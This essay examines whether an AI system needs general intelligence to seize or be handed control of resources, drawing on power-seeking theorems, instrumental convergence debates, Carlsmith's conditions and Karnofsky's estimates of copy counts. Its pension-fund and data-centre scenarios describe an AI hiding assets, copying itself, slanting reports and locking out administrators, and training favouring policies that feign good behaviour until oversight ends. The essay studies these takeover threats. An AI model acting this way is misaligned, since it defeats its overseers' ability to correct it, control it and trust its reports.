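# Does AI Need General Intelligence to Take Control of Resources?

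## What it means for an AI system to control resources

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already trade shares, screen loan applications and help run power grids on behalf of the people who own the money and equipment. They could come to control such resources in a stronger sense in two ways. In a seizure, an AI system gains control that people did not grant and would resist. In a handover, people or institutions give an AI system control, usually in small steps and for ordinary reasons such as cost or speed.

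In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) thought it conceivable that AI could cause human extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence or fully general reasoning, though popular accounts of the danger tend to assume a machine more intelligent than any person. One of their illustrations is a virus, which is not more intelligent than a large animal in any natural sense but can destroy it by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond. The analogy is not evidence about software, but it shows why we should ask how much intelligence each route to control requires. Answering that requires defining "control" and "intelligence" carefully.

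### Ownership, discretion and control

Controlling a resource means having the power to decide in practice what happens to it, regardless of who legally owns it. The resource may be money, computing power, infrastructure or an institution. In a pension fund, for example, the trustees hold legal title to the assets but give an investment manager discretion, meaning authority to act within limits without asking each time. Whoever chooses in practice which shares the fund buys has effective control over those purchases, and that control can gradually shift to someone who has neither legal title nor written authority.

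Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish an AI system's permissions, which are the authorisations people have given it, from its affordances, which are its opportunities to affect the world. A trading program might have permission only to buy and sell shares but run on a server from which it could also reach the fund's bank account. A seizure of resources can begin when a system uses an affordance it has no permission to use. A handover doesn't require this, because people expand the system's permissions.

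Whether people still have the upper hand over an AI system depends on whether they could take back control of the resources, what they would have to give up to do so, and whether they would do it. Control is revocable if people could take it back and would be willing to give up what that required. These questions only make sense for a case in which the system has begun to do something its owners dislike. Owners who are satisfied with a system leave it alone, and the fact that they have never shut it off doesn't mean they can't.

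Published definitions differ in how hard it must be for people to regain control. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), loss of control means that regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Stix and colleagues use an intermediate category, "bounded" loss of control, for very damaging events that people could still contain, perhaps at great cost. Critch and Krueger's stricter term, "prepotent", describes technology that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and that no group of people could stop even if all of them suddenly agreed to.

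The difference matters for handovers. A country might be able to shut down its AI-run payment system only by going a month without wages. Since people could stop the system, it is not prepotent. But if no government would ever accept that month, the AI's control of the system is no longer revocable. Critch and Krueger describe a case of this kind, in which AI leads humanity to extinction while people keep the ability to prevent it at every point but never use it. They then set the category aside.

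The question "would they?" is the least precise part of the test, because willingness to pay changes with circumstances and depends on whose willingness counts. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, make a similar point about control in general, which they define as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They treat control as always relative to somebody and to some level. For example, a fund's trustees may have a say where its members have none, and they may set the target return without choosing any shares.

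Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. If a program ruins the fund, the trustees cannot pay pensions, but the program does not control anything either. AI far below superintelligence could do this kind of harm, which is serious but different from an AI system deciding how the money is spent.

### Breadth, skill and planning

The word "intelligence" covers several properties, and a system can have one without the others. One of these properties is breadth. A narrow system is competent in only one or a few domains, however well it performs there, while a generally intelligent system is competent at most kinds of cognitive task, including unfamiliar ones.

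"Human-level" means about as good as a capable person. It describes how well a system performs, not the range of tasks it can do. The term causes problems when people use it to define artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Keep the Future Human* (2023) objects that it doesn't specify which humans or which capabilities to compare.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best humans in nearly every field, including science, practical wisdom and dealing with other people. The chess computer Deep Blue did not qualify, because it was good at only one thing. Corporations did not qualify either, because Bostrom thought they were too loosely integrated to count as intellects.

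*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes "Levels of AGI", a grid by Google DeepMind researchers that separates performance from generality and grades autonomy separately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give the performance thresholds: "competent" means the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" the 90th, "virtuoso" the 99th, and "superhuman" better than everyone.

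The Go program AlphaGo counts as virtuoso but narrow. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) prints a version of the grid that lists two systems as superhuman but narrow: AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the grid for having only two grades of breadth and proposed five. That seems right, because a trading program that has learned to read the news and draft contracts is no longer narrow in any useful sense but is still far from general.

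Planning is the property that matters most for seizing resources. An optimiser is a process that searches for whatever scores best on some measure. The measure is often a proxy for what people want, as when clicks stand in for satisfaction. A strategic agent also models the world, including itself, and chooses plans based on the outcomes it predicts. AlphaZero has superhuman skill at chess and searches many moves ahead, but its model covers only the board and pieces, not the people who could unplug the computer. A burglar of average ability, by contrast, plans around the alarm and the police. Superhuman skill is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for strategic planning.

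An AI system can also have broad competence but a narrow goal. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which resists any attempt to change that goal. It would need general competence to turn the Earth into paperclip factories, including skill in engineering, logistics and overcoming opposition, so it is not an example of narrow AI. The thought experiment also relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that the same means, above all resources and continued operation, are useful for very different goals.

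These properties partly depend on each other. Keeping a resource while people try to take it away requires several kinds of knowledge, so a strategic agent that understood only share prices would probably fail.

### One fund, three programs

Suppose the trustees of a $2 billion pension fund put a program in charge of investing it. Three versions of that program differ in breadth and planning.

The narrow trader has a fixed mandate to buy and sell shares in 500 listed companies, without borrowing or putting more than 2 percent of the fund into any one of them. Within those limits it might trade better than any person. It has a kind of control, because it decides which shares the fund holds. That control is revocable, since the trustees can end it with one instruction to the broker. The fund would pay some fees and sit idle for a few days, but after a bad month the trustees surely would give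 that instruction. Revoking control does not recover lost money, though, and a fast program can lose a great deal before anyone intervenes.

The general assistant runs the whole fund as told. It chooses investments, negotiates with banks, answers the regulator and writes the papers the trustees use to decide its next instructions. It does not aim to keep the job, and if the trustees ask it to hand the work to a human team, it helps. In the first year, that would cause little disruption. By the tenth year, the fund's analysts have retired, nobody has trained new ones, and rival funds all use their own assistants. Going back would mean two years of poor returns, which the members would not accept. The assistant still obeys every order, and the trustees can still change the fund's broad goals. But decisions below that level now fail the test, and control of them has passed to the assistant even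 though it never sought it.

The strategic agent has the same competence and permissions as the assistant, but keeping the fund is one of its goals. This doesn't imply that it has feelings, only that it predicts what would follow from each available plan and favours plans after which it still runs the fund. On the first morning it controls exactly what the assistant controls, and the trustees could dismiss it just as easily. Unlike the assistant, it treats their power to dismiss it as an obstacle when it plans. It might move assets into accounts that only its own credentials open, copy itself to other machines, or slant its reports so that any change of manager looks reckless. If this works, taking the fund back becomes harder until the trustees cannot or will not do it. If they notice in the third week and switch it off, it no longer controls anything.

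An AI system's motives do not determine who controls the fund. An obedient assistant may be harder to remove after ten years than a clumsy, scheming one in its first month.

### Seized or given, sudden or gradual

Much of the literature sorts loss-of-control scenarios by speed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, contrasts them with older accounts in which AI systems "rapidly seize control". *Signals in the Noise* (2026) similarly distinguishes loss of control that occurs when a system crosses a threshold from loss of control that builds up through drift and dependency. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), the best-known gradual account, describes humanity losing influence as AI replaces people step by step, with no coordinated attempt by AI to gain power.

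Sorting by speed hides a second question, which is whether people granted the control. The fund could change hands in any of four ways.

| | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| **Seized** | The program moves the assets overnight to accounts that only it can open. | The program widens its own access over several years, one unnoticed change at a time. |
| **Given** | During a market crash the trustees sign over full authority in an afternoon. | The trustees pass on one more task each year until no employee can do the work. |

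A sudden global seizure would presumably require a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. The slow seizure in the table can happen without such a lead if nobody checks the access logs.

Deception makes it harder to tell whether an AI system seized resources or was given them. Critch and Krueger suggest that an AI system with enough social skill could manipulate nations into ceding control of their resources, "suddenly or gradually". If the trustees sign because the program has shown them false figures, this counts as seizure, since they would have resisted had they known. If they sign because the program really does invest better, it is a handover, though real cases may well mix the two.

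*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between active and passive loss of control. In the active kind, AI systems get around or oppose human oversight. In the passive kind, people delegate important decisions to AI because of competition or trust, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses one definition for both, in which AI systems operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control".

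Active loss corresponds roughly to seizure and passive loss to handover. Uuk and colleagues assess the evidence only for active loss, and the loss-of-control section of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also focuses on it, so these two reviews cover seizure much more than handover.

### Turing and Wiener

Both worries predate most of the technology. In a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, the mathematician Alan Turing supposed that thinking machines were possible and expected them to overtake people before long, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, Turing concluded in a passage that Critch and Krueger reprint, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". The passage does not specify whether they would do so against resistance. In a BBC broadcast the same year, *Can Digital Computers Think?*,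 Turing considered whether people might keep machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", one of the simplest forms of revocation.

Turing's argument depends on machines becoming more intelligent than people. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued instead in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines can outperform people at a task without exceeding their intelligence in any way, because they are faster and more precise over a limited range. One of his examples was a checkers program that learned from its own record of games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer, although it was still clumsy in the endgame.

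For Wiener, the danger was that machines work faster than people. People may not understand what a machine is doing until long after it has finished, so "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". They need the means to stop the machine, and they also need to know in time that they should. Wiener compared the situation to ataxia, in which a patient with healthy muscles cannot stand up because they cannot sense where their limbs are.

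Wiener also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner has legal title to the factory throughout and could shut it down on any day of those six months.

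## When an optimiser seeks resources and when it does not

Wiener's bottle factory would spend all of its owner's money on making bottles, but it would never take out a loan to make more. Much of the worry about AI and resources concerns systems that would borrow, because more money would help them achieve their goals, whatever those are. The usual reason for expecting this is the claim of instrumental convergence, which applies to some optimisers and not others. An optimiser's skill does not determine whether the claim applies to it.

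### The argument, premise by premise

The argument took its modern form in Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists the means that Omohundro, Bostrom and others have proposed as convergent, including staying in operation, gaining resources, information and cognitive ability, and protecting one's current goals. Protecting goals is the least obvious of these. If engineers rewrote a paperclip-making system to minimise paperclips, fewer paperclips would probably result, so a system that ranks plans by how many paperclips they produce would rank allowing the rewrite low.

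To get from there to an AI system taking control of resources, the argument needs five premises:

1. The system predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses between them by reference to a goal.
2. Some means, such as money and continued operation, raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
3. Systems that choose in this way will therefore tend to pursue those means.
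4. They will pursue them far enough to take control from people who would resist.
5. Developers will not have reliably removed this tendency before they put the system to use.

Showing that a system will pursue money is harder than showing that money would help with most goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's definition conflates the two claims by using the word "implying". Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An agent with several goals may reject a means that would serve one of them very well because it conflicts with the others.

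The step from wanting some resources to taking them from people is harder still. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined an AI system told to make at least one paperclip, which takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. The task needs almost no resources. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that the example works only if the system can take over the world with almost no effort or risk.

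The premise about developers rests partly on what Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, roughly that high intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goal. Tarsney says the premise also requires that developers find it hard to know, before deployment, whether they have given a system the goals they intended. He is unsure how hard this will be.

### A fork with four end states

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to give the claim about useful means a mathematical basis. In their model, a system moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A policy specifies what to do in each state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward possible. They asked where optimal policies lead for most of the reward functions a system might have.

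For example, a program must choose between two branches. One leads only to an end state called "off". The other leads to a hub, from which the program can move to any one of three end states, A, B or C. Once it reaches an end state, it stays there permanently. An observer who knows nothing about the program's rewards draws a reward for each of the four end states independently from the same continuous distribution. Only the end state's reward matters, because the program will spend nearly all its time there.

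The best policy goes wherever the highest of the four rewards is. Ties have probability zero and the draw favours no state, so each end state has a 1/4 chance of holding the highest reward. Three of the four lie beyond the hub:

P(hub) = P(A is best) + P(B is best) + P(C is best) = 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4

With n end states beyond the hub, the probability is n/(n + 1). It does not depend on what the rewards are or on whether the program values staying on.

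Turner and colleagues' theorems do not require rewards to be drawn at random. Any four rewards, say 9, 4, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, of which six put the 9 on "off" and 18 put it beyond the hub. Turner and colleagues call such a set of rearrangements an orbit. They proved that, for a broad class of environments, at least half of every orbit favours the branch with more end states. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raised the bound to three-quarters for one toy environment. They also suggested that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately, since a living Pac-Man can still reach many other states.

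"Power" has an exact meaning in this work. It is the average, over possible reward functions, of how well the system could do from a given state:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward the system can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, "off" has power 1/2, the average of one draw, and the hub has power 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. The hub's power equals the probability of choosing it only because the distribution is uniform. Another distribution would change the power but not the probability.

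### From optimal policies to trained ones

Turner and colleagues interpreted "off" as shutdown and concluded that optimal policies tend to avoid it. They conjectured, but did not prove, that such policies would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They also noted that learned policies, even superhuman ones, are rarely optimal, and that developers try to choose good reward functions rather than choosing them at random. The 3/4 figure also assumes that the program does not give most weight to the next few steps. If it did, the reward at the hub and the delay in getting past it would affect the choice.

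Later work relaxed some of these limits. Turner and Tadepalli argued that the results depend on how easily changing a system's rewards or other settings redirects it from one outcome to another, and that the system need not be optimal. If more outcomes lie beyond the hub, there are more ways to redirect the system there.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, asked what training would change. They considered all the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training. In the video game CoinRun, the coin always sat at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar then assumed that an agent learns one of the fitting goals at random and meets a shutdown option in a new situation. They proved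 that at least n/(n + 1) of the fitting goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, where n is the number of reachable states that it can keep returning to and that offer enough repeated reward. With three such states, the bound is again 3/4.

The proof assumes that, from the new situation, the agent cannot reach any state it saw in training. Training then does not constrain the rewards that matter, so the earlier counting argument applies almost unchanged. This assumption seems too strong for most real systems, since a trading program in an unfamiliar market, for example, still deals in prices, orders and cash. Krakovna and Kramar list it among the assumptions they would like others to relax, along with the assumption that the agent learns a goal at all.

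These results also cover only the states and actions in the model. In the Pac-Man example, the best policies mostly avoid the ghosts but do nothing to protect the machine's plug, which is not in the model. Narrow programs do seek resources in this limited sense. A chess program protects its queen, and a trading program that looks far enough ahead may hold back cash so it can buy next month. Neither seeks anything outside the options it can represent and act on.

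### Thorstad's objections and Tarsney's reply

Thorstad argues that the theorems, even if their assumptions hold, show only that systems tend to keep their options open. To support fears of catastrophe, they would have to show that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. A system with more power in Turner and colleagues' sense is better able to achieve its goals, but those goals might be to benefit humanity or save the whales.

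He also objects to counting states. Suppose engineers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the program can enter but never leave, where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. In the small case above, replacing "off" with five sleeping end states would give sleep a probability of 5/8. Either this prediction is right and the shutdown problem has an easy fix, or it is wrong, because a capable system would treat one kind of sleep much like another, and counting states was a poor guide to begin with. The number 3/4 depends on how somebody chose to divide the world into states, which seems a serious problem for using it as a forecast.

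Thorstad also objects that a result about "most reward functions" does not show how any actual system is likely to behave. He gives the example of an old lady trying to cross the street. There are many ways to harm her and few ways to help her, so most rearrangements of his values would have him harm her. This does not make him likely to do so, because his upbringing could not easily have given him those values. The theorems do not cover training, so they do not show whether it could easily give an AI system rearranged values.

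In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of the critique, Thorstad (2024) complained that such arguments depict a "wise fool", clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to grasp the reasons against doing so. In the 2026 paper, he reports a small test in which he told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. He asked if it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up the research, and it refused, giving moral reasons. The answer is evidence that the model understands the objection, but weaker evidence about what a system would do during a long task. Thorstad grants that it is possible to understand moral reasons without being motivated by them.

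The best reply comes from Tarsney, who was answering the 2024 version. He considers an agent whose goals are unknown to an outsider, so every outcome is equally likely to be the one it values. If one choice lets the agent bring about every result that another would, and at least one more, the agent is strictly more likely to take it. If the choice widens the agent's possibilities in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly might, the agent takes it with probability 1 and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

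This basic result does not depend on counting states, so Dreamland does not undermine it. An agent that stays on can usually do nothing and get roughly what shutdown would have given it, but it can also do other things. If the program at the fork could also reach "off" from the hub, and the delay did not reduce its reward, going to the hub would never be worse than going straight to "off", whatever the rewards and however finely someone divided the states.

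Tarsney acknowledges that real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, and he proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will prefer. For example, an agent that finds most outcomes nearly perfect will want the power to prevent the few bad ones, while one that finds most nearly worthless will want the power to bring about the few good ones. His result predicts most when near-absolute power is within reach, because that would serve almost any goal. It predicts much less in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and uses up resources.

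One agent's power does not always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that each has absolute power to choose the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not defer.

After this exchange, instrumental convergence still seems reasonable as a claim about incentives. It gives some reason to expect a system to seek resources if its goals concern results and it has real opportunities to gain resources. It does not give the probability that any particular system will do so, and it assumes that the system plans.

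### Six conditions and three systems

Carlsmith has done the most to specify what kind of system the argument requires. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) limits the worry to highly capable systems that plan using models of the world, where those models represent fairly accurately what gaining power over people would bring about. He called this last property strategic awareness. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* breaks the requirements down further, using an attempt to take over the world as the main case.

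Four conditions concern the system's agency:

- **Planning ability.** It can search over plans, choose between them by some criterion and carry them out.
- **Behaviour driven by planning.** Planning produces what it does in the case at hand. A language model might be able to write a good plan while its output on some occasion does not come from predicting and comparing consequences.
- **Coherent execution.** It sticks to a plan long enough to complete it, unlike a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and doesn't.
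- **A search that includes takeover plans.** It knows enough to recognise such plans, and they come up when it searches. Someone who goes to fetch coffee does not normally consider conquering the world to make sure of getting it.

Two more conditions concern the system's goals. It must care at least somewhat about outcomes in the world, and over a long enough period for a takeover to succeed and the resulting power to be useful. A takeover that lasts longer than five minutes does not help a system deliver coffee that is due in five minutes. Even a system that meets all six conditions might have no good reason to attempt a takeover, depending on its chances of success and what else it values.

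The table applies the conditions to a Go program such as AlphaZero, the narrow trader from the pension fund example, and a current AI agent, meaning a language model that can use software tools to work through a task.

| Condition | Go program | Narrow trader | Current AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning ability | Yes, over moves | Over trades, if it looks ahead at all | Yes, across many domains |
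| Behaviour driven by planning | Yes | Yes, if it picks trades by predicted results | Often, but not on every occasion |
| Coherent execution | Yes, for one game | Yes, within its mandate | Usually, for the length of a task |
| Search includes takeover plans | No | No | Possible, but unlikely on an ordinary task |
| Cares about outcomes | Only the result on the board | Only the fund's measured return | To some degree |
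| Long enough time horizon | No, it stops at the end of the game | Rarely | Depends on the task |

The Go program meets the first three conditions within its game but fails at the search, because it only considers plans made up of legal moves. The trader also fails at the search if it plans ahead, and fails the first condition if it only converts today's prices into orders by a fixed formula. Giving it a ten-year horizon would not change the result, because its options would still be orders for shares in 500 companies.

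Whether the AI agent would seek resources varies with the task. In a later essay, Carlsmith judges that existing agents already meet many of the conditions, but he finds the time horizon harder to assess. An agent with ten minutes to finish a piece of code might benefit from breaking into other computers for extra processing power, but it might not have time. The time horizon is the first condition that clearly fails on such a task. If someone asks the agent to help a company grow over five years, none of the six conditions clearly fails, and whether it would seek power depends on its incentives.

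Developers might also give a system a long horizon by accident. Carlsmith's example is a system trained to be harmless that comes to interpret "harmless" as ruling out harm even in the distant future. But he sees no strong commercial reason to build systems that optimise over unlimited periods, and he thinks many useful tasks are too short to encourage acquiring resources on a large scale.

The conditions are easier to meet for smaller seizures than for world takeover. Carlsmith says that readers can substitute another kind of power-seeking for takeover, such as taking resources or interfering with shutdown. The strategic agent running the pension fund would need to plan only as far ahead as the next trustees' meeting, and moving one set of credentials might take seconds. Its search would have to cover bank accounts, access rights and the people who can dismiss it, but not armies or power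 stations.

A narrow system could conceivably meet this lower standard if its domain contained the resource and the means of keeping it. For example, a program that manages a data centre might have the goal of keeping certain jobs running, permission to change who can log in, and a model of how administrators stop jobs. Locking out an administrator would then be one of the options it searches, and it could find that option without knowing anything about law, finance or ordinary conversation. The Go program lacks this kind of knowledge about its own position. General intelligence would supply it, but a fairly small model of the relevant facts might too. Whether the data-centre program could keep the administrators out once they noticed is a separate question about capability.

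### Resource-seeking that training selects

Under instrumental convergence, an AI seeks resources because they help it achieve its goal. In Part II of *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes another way that resource-seeking could arise. Training searches through a huge number of policies and keeps refining those that score well. If some policies aim to increase their own influence, training may keep them too, because scoring well is a good way to gain influence.

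Suppose a developer tests thousands of candidate programs for the pension fund and keeps those with the best returns. One candidate aims for good returns. Another aims to control as much money as possible, and its world model predicts that trustees give money to programs with good returns. Both produce good returns in the test, so the developer cannot tell them apart by their scores. The developer could add a test for trustworthiness, but then the second candidate would do best by appearing trustworthy.

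Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. One reason for worry is that many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the goal the developer intended is a narrow target. One reason for reassurance is that training changes policies gradually, so a policy may learn to do roughly the right thing early, when influence-seeking would be too crude to earn a good score. But he adds that once a system is sophisticated enough, making it slightly more influence-seeking could improve its score as much as making its idea of the intended goal slightly more accurate. He thinks it very plausible that developers would run into influence-seeking by default, but his essay offers no experiment to support this.

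Ngo and colleagues make a related argument in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), but only for policies at the level of artificial general intelligence. A policy with misaligned goals would behave well as long as it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. The reward it earned would reinforce the misaligned goals that led it to behave well. Once it detected that training was over, it would seek power more directly.

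Both arguments apply only to a policy that understands certain things about the world. Christiano's begins only when training searches over policies that "understand the world well enough", and he doesn't say how well that is. The policy in the fund example must at least represent that somebody is judging it, what they reward, and that passing leads to control of money later. To follow Ngo and colleagues' pattern, it must also be able to tell when the judging has stopped. A model that contains only share prices cannot represent any of this, however accurate its forecasts. But none of it obviously requires superintelligence or expertise in most fields, since a person of ordinary ability who behaves well during a probationary period understands as much.

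Selection can also favour expansion without understanding. Christiano's examples of patterns that expand their own influence include organisms and growth-obsessed companies. Suppose the trustees run fifty simple trading programs and each month move money to the ones that gained most. After two years, much of the fund may sit with programs that took large risks and were lucky. None of them modelled the trustees or sought a larger share, but the rule for allocating money favoured risk-taking. If the trustees change the rule, these programs will keep trading as before and lose their share, except any that happen to do well under the new rule. A program that understood the old rule could anticipate the change and act before the trustees made it.

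## How much capability seizing resources would take

The capability a program needs to seize resources depends on which resources it seizes and who tries to take them back. A program that locked administrators out of a data centre would have to keep them out once they noticed. They could cut the power, restore a backup or call the police. Running up a company's computing bill overnight takes little skill if nobody is watching the account, but holding the company's data centres for a year against its staff, its bank and the courts takes far more.

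Most writers have focused on the largest case, in which AI systems defeat everyone at once. Some think this would take a single intellect far beyond any person's. Others think a very large number of systems about as able as people would be enough, or that a few specific capabilities would suffice.

### A superintelligence with a decisive lead

Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean technological and other advantages sufficient to achieve "complete world domination", a definition Carlsmith quotes from *Superintelligence*. How much advantage is enough depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry points out that technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. It adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, because whoever dominates may also have to be safe from later attacks.

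Bostrom expects a superintelligence to reach this position, reasoning from human history. He argues that people dominate other animals because slightly better mental faculties let them pass on culture, so a much greater intelligence should bring extreme power. *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 reading-group discussion of his chapter on the subject, raises the good question of whether general intelligence mattered less than the ability to store and communicate information, since passing on culture depends on that ability.

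The same chapter lists "cognitive superpowers" that would matter most to an AI system trying to take over. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, paraphrases them. As Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, describes them, they come to roughly this:

- intelligence amplification, or doing the research that makes its own successors more capable
- strategising, which includes never starting an attempt that people might detect and stop
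- social manipulation
- hacking into software across the world
- technology research, above all into weapons that are cheap, quick to build and able to overpower armies
- economic productivity, or making vast wealth quickly for itself or its human allies

A system might not need all six at the start. *Superintelligence 8* gives the example of an AI that uses strong research skills to build social skills. One participant suggested that a system good at manipulation could get human researchers to improve it, and that one good at hacking could steal money to pay them. A system that starts out narrow might therefore have broad abilities by the time it takes control. But to recognise which skill it lacked and why that skill would help, it would already need a model of the world that extends well beyond its specialism.

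Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the best-known recent version of the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligence would predictably win even though nobody can predict how, just as a beginner can expect to lose to the chess program Stockfish without foreseeing its moves. The comparison is only partly fair, because chess players start with the same pieces, while people would start a contest over resources with the armies, the power stations and the off switch. A strong chess player who gives up a queen and both rooks can lose to a mediocre one, and the dispute is about how large a handicap intelligence can overcome.

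*Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014) opened a discussion of how much capability an AI would need to seize resources. One participant, Joshua Fox, offered the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as precedents, since in each a few hundred men defeated millions. Others replied that the Spaniards had help from diseases they carried by accident and from local rebels who joined them in large numbers. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo later answered that an AI could have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them.

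That seems a fair reply, but Cortés's victory is weak evidence about superintelligence. He beat the Aztecs because he had better weapons and they were divided and hit by an epidemic, not because he was more intelligent. The case is better evidence that a few specific advantages can be enough to win.

The discussion also considered how large an economic lead a team would need. One estimate was that a team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano pointed out that even this would leave it with a modest share of total output. Multiplying the budget by 10,000 gives $10 trillion, about a tenth of world output in 2021. At 1,000 times, the team would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and Christiano thought a firm that grew rich this way was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get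 away with stealing everyone else's.

He made an exception for sudden changes in what is valuable. If AI research went quickly from a small part of the economy to most of what mattered, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent. A slow change wouldn't matter much.

Carlsmith similarly finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence would have a decisive advantage if capabilities rose extremely fast. He doesn't think it obvious, because its developer would have somewhat weaker AI systems guarding it and rival developers would have strong systems of their own. However, relying on other powerful AI systems to keep the first one in check creates a risk that several of them will cooperate, or that each will separately stop taking instructions.

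### Human-level ability in large numbers

Karnofsky argues that the danger does not depend on superintelligence. He imagines AI systems that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do, but no better, and asks whether they would win if, "for some weird reason", they coordinated to overthrow humanity.

His answer relies on the fact that training an AI system takes far more computation than running it. Once training ends, the developer still has the hardware and can use it to run copies. Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computation human-level AI would need by comparison with biological systems such as the brain. The unit is the FLOP, one elementary arithmetic operation. He assumes 10³⁰ FLOP to train the system, around 2036, and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run one copy:

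10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds

10¹⁶ seconds ÷ (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds per year) ≈ 317 million years

The computing power used to train the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky puts that at over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. He treats this number as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to use the hardware more efficiently.

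The inputs are very uncertain. Karnofsky's running cost is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and substituting her figure alone would cut the total to about 30 million. But he says that using all of her central assumptions would give a larger total than his, because he deliberately chose values that fit an early arrival. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a critique of his post, puts the cost of the training run at $10 trillion at 2021 prices, or a tenth of a year's world output.

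### The same sum with hardware of 2026

Redoing the calculation for a leading developer in 2026 requires six assumptions. These are round numbers chosen to show the rough scale, and they do not describe any particular company's machines.

1. The developer has the equivalent of one million Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.
2. Training uses 40 percent of that speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.
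3. Training lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.
4. One copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, as Karnofsky assumed.
5. Running copies is as efficient as training.
6. The trained system can do whatever a remote worker can do.

The hardware then delivers 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, and the training run uses about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Dividing as before gives:

3.5 × 10²⁷ ÷ 10¹⁴ ÷ (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.1 million years

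This is nearly 300 times smaller than Karnofsky's result. If the developer kept the same machines running for a year instead of 100 days, they could run 4 million copies at once. That is more than the number of people in the US armed forces, but less than 0.1 percent of the world's working-age population. Running 300 million copies would take 75 such developers.

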